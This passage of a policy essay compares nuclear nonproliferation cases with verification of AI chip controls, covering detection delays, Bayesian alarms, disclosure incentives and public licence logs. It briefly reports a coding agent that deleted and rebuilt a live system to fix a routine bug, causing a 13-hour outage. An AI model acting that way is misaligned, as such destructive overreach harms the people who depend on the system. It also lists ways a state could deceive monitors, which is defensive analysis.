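Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow is inside a mountain near Qom. Satellite images that the IAEA later bought showed construction between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, although Iran said it had decided to build the plant in 2007. Iran told the IAEA about the site on 21 September 2009, and the American, British and French leaders revealed it four days later. American officials said their intelligence services had by then watched it for several years. The plant began enriching uranium to 20% in December 2011.

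Syria started building a reactor in its eastern desert in about 2001, with North Korean help. American analysts noticed the building in satellite images but could not tell what it was for. Israel obtained photographs of the inside in early 2007 and shared them with the United States that spring. Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on 6 September 2007. Newspapers soon reported that the target was nuclear, but the US government did not describe the evidence publicly until 24 April 2008. It briefed the IAEA at about the same time, so the agency responsible for inspecting Syria learned the details roughly a year after Israel and the United States did.

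### The dates compared

The table gives the date when any foreign government or the IAEA first knew, which may be earlier than when the IAEA knew. The dates when intelligence services first learned of a site are less certain than the others.

| Case | State began | Outsiders first knew | Public learned | State obtained what it wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea cuts seals | 21 December 2002 | Same day; warning on 12 December | By 22 December 2002 | Plutonium by June 2003; bomb test in October 2006 |
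| Iran removes cameras | 8–9 June 2022 | 8 June 2022 | 8 June 2022 | Unclear |
| Iran suspends cooperation | 2 July 2025 | Same day | Same day | Unknown |
| Iraq's enrichment programme | About 1982 | Mid-1991 | Mid-1991 | Never |
| Natanz | 2000–01 | By mid-2002 | 14 August 2002 | Enriched uranium in April 2006 |
| Fordow | By 2006 | Before 2009 | 25 September 2009 | 20% enriched uranium in December 2011 |
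| Syria's reactor | About 2001 | Early 2007 | Press reports from September 2007; US account on 24 April 2008 | Never |

Outsiders learned of the open breaches within hours, and the state announced the first two beforehand. Hidden programmes usually lasted for years before outsiders understood them, about nine years in Iraq and six in Syria. Outsiders learned of Natanz sooner, but only after a year or more of construction.

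Governments sometimes also knew long before the public did. They waited more than a year to give an official account of the Syrian reactor, and apparently several years to disclose Fordow. Waiting can protect a source or keep a military option open, but it adds to the publication lag. The public still learned of Fordow more than two years before the plant began making 20% enriched uranium. In the example of a seized data centre, only 30 days are left, so a delay a tenth as long as the Syrian one would use up all of them.

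In all four hidden cases, the first warning came from defectors, opposition groups, intelligence services or a combination of them, not from a routine inspection. This supports the expectation that people would be the best source on secret preparations to unlock chips. Inspections still limited what these states could do at declared sites, which is one reason they built elsewhere.

If intelligence services had a 5% chance each month of finding a secret chip laboratory, as assumed in the previous section, they would find it after 20 months on average. Iraq and Syria kept their nuclear programmes secret for much longer. If discovery took five years on average, with a constant monthly chance, the services would have a 33% chance of finding a two-year project before it ended, instead of 71%. For a three-month project, the chance would be about 5% instead of 14%.

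Even five years could be too optimistic, because the table cannot include programmes nobody discovered. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before President F. W. de Klerk confirmed their existence in March 1993, though other governments had long suspected a programme. But satellite images are now much cheaper and more frequent than in the 1980s, so a large building like Syria's reactor might attract attention sooner.

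### Continuity of knowledge

Because inspectors can't weigh and analyse every container of uranium on every visit, they measure each one once, seal it and check later that the seal is intact. The original measurement remains valid as long as the seals, cameras and records show no gap. The IAEA calls this unbroken record continuity of knowledge.

A gap in monitoring means that inspectors can no longer rely on their old measurements, but it does not prove that the state did anything wrong. How easily they can establish a new count depends on what they were counting. They can remeasure the contents of a container after its seal breaks, as long as the container is still there. But if a workshop has been making centrifuges without cameras, inspectors can count only the ones the state shows them and cannot know how many others the workshop made.

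After Iran removed the IAEA's monitoring cameras in 2022, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, gave it three to four weeks to put them back. If Iran did so and the stored recordings stayed under seal, the agency might still be able to check Iran's account of its centrifuge production, because a workshop can make only a limited number of centrifuges in that time. Grossi called the chance of recovery "very, very small", according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. Iran did not restore the cameras in time, and the IAEA's September 2025 report concluded that the agency would not be able to recover its lost knowledge of Iran's centrifuge production.

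The uranium is different because inspectors could in principle measure it again, but they would depend on Iran to present all of it. Suppose Iran showed them 400 kg of its most highly enriched uranium and said the bombing had buried the rest. The missing 41 kg would contain about one significant quantity. To check this explanation, inspectors might have to dig through collapsed tunnels, and they would still be unsure what to expect.

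Rebuilding a complete history of a state's nuclear material can take years, even if its government cooperates. In early 2002, the IAEA (2002) estimated that, with full cooperation, it would need three to four years to verify that North Korea had declared all its nuclear material. Inspectors had been unable to do this work since 1993.

Chips would be easier to recount than centrifuges because each has its own identity and manufacturers know how many they have sold. Ten inspectors, dividing the chips between them and spending a minute on each, could check a data centre with 100,000 chips in about 21 working days. Signed heartbeats, if genuine, could provide a first count within an hour.

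Finding out what had happened to the chips while nobody was watching would be harder. By the sampling formula used earlier, if 1% of all the chips had been altered, inspectors would need to examine about 300 at random to have a 95% chance of finding an altered one. At an hour per chip, a team of four could do this in about ten working days. Even if the inspectors found nothing, the state could still have altered several hundred chips. If it had used a software attack and then restored the original software, the inspectors might find no trace of it.

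During a month without monitoring, a state could copy a model's weights from the data centre or use the chips to train a new model. It would still have the copied weights or the new model even if inspectors later found every chip in its rack with a valid licence and an unbroken seal.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Nuclear material leaves physical traces that can expose a lie years later. In 1992, North Korea told the IAEA that it had extracted a small amount of plutonium once. Analysis of samples indicated that it had done so several times, which led to the dispute over its inspections in 1993. In 2003, Iran renovated a workshop in Tehran before letting inspectors take samples, but they still found particles of enriched uranium. In 2008, inspectors also found uranium particles at the site of Syria's reactor, even though Syria had demolished the remains and put up a new building.

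Computation leaves no comparable trace. A chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same afterwards as one that has done permitted work, and an operator can erase the records. Tamper evidence is the closest substitute, but it cannot show what the chip computed. Inspectors who arrived a year later would therefore have a much weaker case than inspectors had against Iran or Syria.

Physical traces can also mislead, as the Tehran workshop showed. Iran said the most highly enriched particles came from contaminated equipment it had bought abroad, and the IAEA later found the evidence largely supported this. The IAEA took about two years to reach that finding, which would be far too long for any of the delay windows considered here.

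While monitoring is still working, chips have an advantage over nuclear material because they can report their own status, for example in an hourly signed message. The nearest nuclear equivalent was an instrument at Natanz that continuously measured enrichment, and Iran turned it off in June 2022. If every governed accelerator sent such messages to several countries, a few hundred missing accelerators could be noticed sooner than a few kilograms of uranium missing from a large processing plant, where measurement errors can hide small losses.

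Speed is a more serious difference. Iran, Iraq and Syria had to build large plants before they could make any bomb material, which gave outsiders years to discover them. A host state that wants to unlock chips already has the building, the electricity supply and the chips. Even North Korea, which already had its plants and fuel rods, needed about six months to extract the plutonium. Unlocking the chips would take 83 days in the workshop example, and perhaps less than a day for a state that had a software flaw to exploit.

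A hidden data centre could also be smaller than a hidden enrichment plant. Iran designed Fordow for about 3,000 centrifuges and had to dig into a mountain to protect them. The 2,000 diverted chips in the earlier example would fit in an ordinary building.

The nuclear record is also too encouraging a guide to some chip cases. The United States and its allies, which have some of the world's strongest intelligence services, closely watched Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. But many of the largest data centres are in the United States and China, which are harder for foreign spies to penetrate.

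## Whether a warning would be believed and made public

A foreign keyholder could know that a government is unlocking AI chips and still be unable to stop it. The keyholder has to convince other governments, and in some cases somebody also has to tell the public. Either step can come first. In January 2022, many Europeans expected Russia to invade Ukraine while their own intelligence services doubted it. With Syria's reactor and Iran's plant at Fordow, governments told one another long before they told the public.

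### How far to believe an alarm

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. In this illustrative example, a keyholder starts with a 0.1% chance each month that the host state will seize a particular data centre. A seizure has a 95% chance of stopping every heartbeat from the site. Power cuts, network faults and other ordinary problems do the same in 0.5% of months without a seizure. If all the heartbeats stop, the probability of a seizure is

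(0.001 × 0.95) ÷ (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.005) ≈ 16%

This alarm would catch nearly every seizure and go off by mistake only about once in 17 years. When it did go off, it would still probably be a false alarm, because seizures are much rarer than outages.

Independent evidence can quickly raise the probability that a seizure has happened. Suppose an employee reports that engineers are opening the chips' casings, and the keyholder judges this report 20 times more likely if there has been a seizure than if there has not. This factor is the report's likelihood ratio, which measures its strength as evidence. After the heartbeats stopped, the odds of a seizure were about 0.19 to 1. Multiplying them by 20 gives 3.8 to 1, or a probability of about 79%.

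Observers who start with different expectations can reach very different conclusions from the same evidence.

| Monthly chance of a seizure before the alarm | After all heartbeats stop | After the employee's report as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2% | 28% |
| 0.1% | 16% | 79% |
| 1% | 66% | 97% |

If the chance of a seizure is 16%, a keyholder would be reckless to accuse a government in public. Holding back new licences for a day could still be sensible if a seizure would do more than about six times as much harm as interrupting the work. Keyholders can act before they are sure if the action is easy to reverse.

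A patient state could also make the alarm less convincing by causing harmless outages for a year or two before a seizure. If all the heartbeats stopped in 5% of ordinary months, another stoppage would raise the probability of a seizure to only about 2%. Keyholders would have to investigate frequent outages even when each had a good explanation.

### What the host state could say

The host state would probably offer an innocent explanation for the missing heartbeats, and it might be true. The table lists four likely explanations, the evidence that would count against each, and how a state could prepare for the challenge.

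| Explanation | Evidence against it | How a state could prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Network fault | Neighbouring buildings on the same cables are still online, or the site does not use its backup satellite link | Cut off the whole district |
| Cyberattack | The operator will not give outside experts a copy of the malicious software or let them examine a server | Stage a real attack on its own site |
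| Maintenance | Nobody gave notice, no contractor has a matching order, or the chips do not come back on time | Schedule real work months ahead |
| Emergency powers | The government keeps inspectors out and refuses to switch the chips off | Claim that national defence depends on the chips |

A network fault is the easiest explanation to check, since engineers abroad can test other connections in the area within hours. But real outages can last most of a day. In December 2025, according to Bollinger and colleagues, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business caused a 13-hour outage when it deleted and rebuilt the live system to fix a routine bug. A similar accident could explain half a day of missing heartbeats, but not a week.

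A cyberattack is a more useful excuse because it gives the state a reason to disconnect the site, bring in its own engineers and keep foreigners out. Investigators can take weeks to work out what happened in a real attack, and the state would only need to keep them busy until it had unlocked the chips.

When a government uses emergency powers, it admits that it has taken over the building, and its legal claim may be valid. The dispute is then about what it plans to do with the chips. If it only wants to protect them, it could let inspectors watch it switch them off. If it needs them to keep working, it could ask for licences and say what the work is. A government that did neither would be harder to believe.

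The most informative tests are easy for an innocent state to pass and hard for a guilty one. Suppose 90% of innocent states would admit an outside engineer within two days, but only 5% of guilty ones would. If the probability of a seizure was 16% before the request, a refusal would raise it to 64% and a visit would lower it to about 1%. If half of all innocent states refused, perhaps because their data centres did military work, a refusal would raise it to only 27%.

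If an agreement required every state to admit an engineer, fewer states would refuse for innocent reasons, so a refusal would be stronger evidence of a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that in nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors can presume that an uncooperative state is hiding a violation.

### Why those who know may stay silent

A government that discovers a breach may hide it. Carnegie and Carson (2018) argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicity can do harm. It may persuade other states that the rules are weaker than they had thought, and it may frighten the violator's rivals into breaking the rules themselves.

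In their mathematical model, one state breaks the rules, an enforcer state finds out, and a third state does not know. The enforcer reveals the breach if pressure would make the violator stop, or if the third state would obey the rules regardless. It hides the breach if the violator would not stop under pressure and the third state would break the rules only if it learned of the breach.

Carnegie and Carson compared the model with how the United States handled 13 secret nuclear weapons programmes. It concealed what it knew about five of them: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and Iraq before 1990. By 1969, the United States had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon. That July, Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". American officials feared that Arab states would seek their own weapons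 or Soviet nuclear protection, and that countries further away would be less willing to sign the new Non-Proliferation Treaty.

All 13 cases fit the model, although the United States had more than one reason to stay quiet about Pakistan. This is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because Carnegie and Carson also decided how to classify each case. The public did not necessarily learn of the other eight programmes, because Carnegie and Carson count a private message to another government as publicity. Some of these cases may show only that the United States told its allies.

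The same reasoning could keep an attempt to unlock AI chips secret. A government that found out early would have a reason to go public, because keyholders could still withhold licences. If it found out when the state had already unlocked most of its chips and little time was left, it would be more likely to stay silent, because it might fear that publicity would only encourage rivals to unlock their own.

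Other governments might want to warn publicly but fear exposing their sources. The host state can work out from a photograph or a quoted conversation which satellite, telephone or official it came from. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that international organisations can help if they are able to use intelligence while keeping it secret. According to PoliSciData's summary of the article, IAEA members shared more intelligence when the agency became better at protecting it, and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. Sharing intelligence also gave those states some subtle influence over the agency, according to the same summary.

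Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, also considers such sharing risky for both sides but critical to verifying arms control. Sharing would help convince other governments that a state was unlocking chips, but it would do less to convince the public, because an agency that has promised to protect a source cannot easily publish the evidence.

Allies of the host state would have further reasons for caution. Britain and the United States share much of their intelligence, so a British government that exposed an American seizure could lose information it needs for its own defence. A company that held a key might hesitate because it had customers and employees in the host state, or because it worried that a public warning would reveal a flaw in its product.

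Officials also fear being remembered for raising a false alarm about a nuclear-armed government. Waiting for more evidence feels safer because many of their colleagues will probably wait too.

### A false warning about Iraq

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, had biological weapons and mobile facilities for making them, and probably had chemical weapons. After the March 2003 invasion, American investigators found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme or mobile weapons facilities, and no substantial stocks of chemical weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, a presidential commission told George W. Bush that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements.

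The WMD Commission's *Case Study* explains how this happened. Nearly all the information about the mobile facilities came from one source, code-named Curveball, who had invented it. Analysts gave his stories too much weight because the stories fitted what they already believed. Some intelligence officials came to seriously doubt Curveball before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case to the United Nations, but nobody told Powell.

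Repetition made weak evidence look stronger, because reports on the same subject reached the president day after day and seemed to confirm one another even when they all came from one source. In the chip example, a rumour with a likelihood ratio of 3 should raise the probability of a seizure from 16% to 36%. A keyholder who received the same rumour through four intelligence services and treated it as four independent reports would put the probability at 94%.

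Analysts also dismissed evidence against their view. Iraq had bought aluminium tubes that most US agencies believed were for enriching uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had already declared to inspectors. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. The WMD Commission concluded that the analysts had created a theory that was almost impossible to disprove. Keyholders would make the same mistake if they treated a refused inspection as evidence of unlocking but did not treat an inspection that found nothing wrong as evidence against it.

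### A true warning about Ukraine

Memories of Iraq made a later and much better warning harder to believe. In autumn 2021, American and British intelligence services concluded that Russia might be preparing to invade Ukraine and take Kyiv. President Biden ordered officials to share as much intelligence as possible with allies and to publish some of it. Officials from several agencies first checked that each item would not expose a source.

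Taipei Times' *The Phone Call* (2026), which draws on interviews with more than 100 insiders, describes how slowly others came to agree.

| Who | When they accepted that a full-scale invasion was coming |
|---|---|
| American and British intelligence leaders | By mid-November 2021, they saw a real chance of one |
| Ukrainian military intelligence | A small group began quiet preparations in January 2022 |
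| Polish intelligence | In the last two weeks |
| President Zelensky of Ukraine | Apparently in the last day or so |
| French and German intelligence | Not before the invasion on 24 February 2022 |

The sceptics had seen much of the same evidence. France's ambassador to Ukraine recalled that the French had the same information about the troops but disagreed about what Putin intended. A British official said that the French and Germans began by asking why Putin would invade, while the British asked why he wouldn't. In the Bayesian example, the French and Germans would be starting at 0.01% and the British at 1%.

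The Europeans thought the Russian force was far too small to hold a country where even 10% of the people resisted, and that Putin was too rational to try. They were right that the plan was bad, but Putin went ahead with it anyway. A government might likewise seize AI chips because its engineers made an unrealistic promise.

Protecting sources also made the warning less persuasive, because allies often received the most sensitive intelligence without being told where it came from. One European foreign minister remembered the Americans saying, "You have to take our word for it", and told Secretary of State Antony Blinken about having believed them in 2003.

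Ordinary Europeans may have been easier to convince than their intelligence services. *The crisis of European security* (European Council on Foreign Relations, 2022) reports a late-January poll in seven countries on whether Russia was likely to invade Ukraine again that year. Most respondents in six of the countries said yes, including 73% in Poland, 52% in Germany and 51% in France, though the three-point margin of error makes the German and French majorities uncertain.

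The poll did not ask about an attack on Kyiv, the part of the warning that French and German intelligence rejected. It also cannot separate the effect of the American disclosures from the effect of the Russian troops, which people could see in commercial satellite images. But it suggests that publishing a warning can persuade the public before every government agrees with it.

Zelensky was reluctant partly because he feared that talk of war would cause panic and wreck the economy before Russia invaded. A Ukrainian military intelligence general later said that panic could have brought the country down. The army's commander at the time, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, thought the government should have declared martial law by February at the latest so that he could move troops into position. A government that learned of a threatened seizure of AI chips might face a similar choice between preparing openly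 and keeping people calm.

American and British analysts were also wrong to expect Russia to take Kyiv within weeks. When Ukraine's defence minister asked the Pentagon for more and better weapons in November 2021, officials firmly refused. He compared Ukraine to a neighbour with three days to live, who gets pity but no expensive medicine. Foreign governments could similarly detect a seizure of chips but assume that the locks would fail within days, and give up while there was still time to act.

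About 100 days passed between the American briefing to NATO's intelligence chiefs in mid-November and the invasion of Ukraine. Poland, which had strong reasons to take the threat seriously, took around 12 weeks to be convinced. In the earlier example of a seized data centre, only 30 days are left.

### Public logs of licences

Keyholders could reduce the risk of silence by publishing information automatically, as already happens with the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Certificate authorities sign these certificates. In 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. Engineers responded by creating Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that anyone can search for certificates that should not exist. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless the operators of at least two logs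 have promised to record it.

The logs are append-only, so their operators can add entries but cannot secretly remove or change old ones. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, explains the method. The log calculates a hash of each entry, a short code that changes if the entry does. It then joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash is left. Anyone who saved yesterday's final hash can ask for proof that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries.

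Laurie and colleagues note that the same method could record any digital data, so keyholders could use it for operating licences. If 100,000 chips each renewed a licence every four days, the log would gain about 9 million entries a year. Proving that nobody had altered earlier entries would take at most 25 hashes, or less than a kilobyte if each hash were 32 bytes.

Chips could reject any licence that lacks signed receipts from logs in two countries. The host state could then no longer force keyholders to issue secret licences, and journalists could see for themselves when a site's renewals stopped.

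The log would usually not reveal compelled licensing, because the coerced keyholders' entries would look normal. Observers might become suspicious only if the state demanded something unusual, such as licences for far more work.

A detailed public log would also let rivals see how many chips a site was running, when it expanded and perhaps when it began a large training run. A state may therefore believe that proving its compliance makes it less secure, a problem Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security trade-off. Keyholders could instead publish only the hashes and keep the licences private. The public could then count the entries and check that nobody had removed any, but would depend on the keyholders to explain them.

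### Somebody has to read the log

Public information is useful only if somebody looks at it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a certificate authority called Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that belongs to the American company Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. Cloudflare admits in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) that it did not notice the certificates for about 18 months, even though they were in the public logs.

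Cloudflare was better placed than most to notice, because it helps to run the logs and sells a service that monitors them. But its monitoring did not cover certificates for numerical addresses. It also received so many alerts that staff could not check them all, and it had left alerts off for some of its domains. After somebody raised the matter on a public forum on 1 September 2025, Cloudflare misclassified two direct reports. It noticed a message to a public mailing list on 3 September.

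Cloudflare declared an incident 69 minutes after the message, and Microsoft began blocking the certificates that evening. Fina said it had issued them for internal testing and had destroyed the secret keys. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse but could not verify that the keys were gone. With a log of chip licences, too, a problem could go unnoticed for a long time, then draw a fast response and an innocent explanation that nobody could fully check.

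More than 650,000 domains use Cloudflare's certificate monitoring service. Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* describes a "noise problem" caused by routine certificate renewals. The chips in the example would renew 25,000 licences a day. If software wrongly flagged one renewal in 1,000, staff would receive 25 false alarms a day. Keyholders would need to pay staff to investigate the alarms, and would need to test them regularly with staged incidents.

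### Automatic alarms and rules for publication

A data centre's monitoring system could send each alarm to every keyholder at once, so that no single government could hide it. If five foreign keyholders each had an independent 30% chance of telling the public about a serious alarm, there would be an 83% chance that at least one did so. That chance would be much lower if all five relied on the host state for their defence and were afraid to offend it.

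An alarm need not stop the chips automatically. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends caution with monitoring systems that can also enforce the rules, and suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Keyholders could follow this advice by sending the warning automatically but voting on whether to withhold licences. A technical fault would then be less likely to shut down a hospital's AI system or start a diplomatic crisis.

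Keyholders could also agree in advance what to publish and when. For example, they might promise to issue a short statement whenever a whole site had sent no heartbeats for 24 hours. The statement would give the facts and the host state's explanation without accusing anyone. Officials would have less reason to fear blame for a false alarm because they would be following an agreed rule.

Such a rule would let keyholders publish a warning while experts are still confirming it. In the earlier example, keyholders notice the seizure on day 3, experts confirm its purpose on day 17, and the public hears about it on day 24. Under the rule, the public would learn the basic facts on day 4. If the keyholders also published the experts' findings as soon as they were ready, 13 days would remain to respond instead of 6.

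The rule would cause more false public alarms. With 50 governed data centres and the outage rate in the Bayesian example, about three sites a year would lose all their heartbeats. Outages shorter than 24 hours, like Amazon's, would not lead to a statement, but a statement about a longer one at a military site could reveal a weakness to an enemy. The keyholders could delay the statement briefly if, say, four out of five agreed. A larger exception would bring back the discretion the rule was meant to remove.

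### When the government controls the news

All these measures are weaker if the government seizing the chips also rules the people who need the warning. It could block foreign websites, order newspapers not to publish, or cut off the internet. Egypt's government shut down almost all internet access on 28 January 2011, during mass protests, and restored it about five days later. A shutdown of that length would take up most of the six days left for a response in the original example.

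A complete shutdown would also attract attention, because it would stop heartbeats from every data centre in the country that had no other connection, and foreign governments would notice within minutes. It would disrupt banks, hospitals and the government's own work. A president trying to make a seizure look routine would probably prefer to suppress particular reports. In the United States, a 1934 law lets the president shut down or take over wire communications during war or the threat of war, but the country has many separate networks, and courts could intervene.

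Courts can also delay publication. In June 1971, the Nixon administration obtained an order that stopped The New York Times from publishing more of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Fifteen days later, the Supreme Court allowed the newspaper to resume. Other newspapers had by then published parts of the papers. An employee with evidence of unlocking could therefore make timely publication more likely by giving it to several newspapers, including some abroad.

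The public can respond quickly when an abuse of power is obvious. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television late on 3 December 2024. His military command then banned political activity and placed the media under its control. Opposition politicians used live video to call people to parliament, and members voted to end martial law about two and a half hours after the announcement. The internet was still working, everyone had heard the declaration, and the constitution gave parliament clear authority to reverse it. If a state tried to unlock chips in secret, the internet might still work, but the public would not know about the attempt and no institution would have such clear authority to reverse it.

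A government can make people distrust a warning instead of silencing it. A foreign official might give a keyholder's evidence a likelihood ratio of 20, while a voter who suspects foreign interference gives it only 2. If both started with an estimate of 16%, the official's would rise to 79% and the voter's to 28%. Domestic keyholders from rival political parties, state governments or the courts might be more persuasive.

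Public logs could help citizens check the evidence themselves, but Laurie and colleagues warn that a dishonest log can show different versions to different people. A government could force a domestic log to show its citizens a false record of normal renewals while people abroad saw that renewals had stopped. Keyholders could make this harder by publishing each day's final hash in newspapers and sending it to libraries and legislators. Anyone who could still compare the domestic log's latest hash with one from abroad would see that they did not match.

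The warning might not need to reach the whole public at first. In the United States, an automatic message to all 535 members of Congress, the federal courts and the state governors would give many people with legal authority the same facts at the same time. They would need to know beforehand what the warning meant and what they could lawfully do about it. Otherwise they could spend the remaining days asking the president's own officials to explain it.
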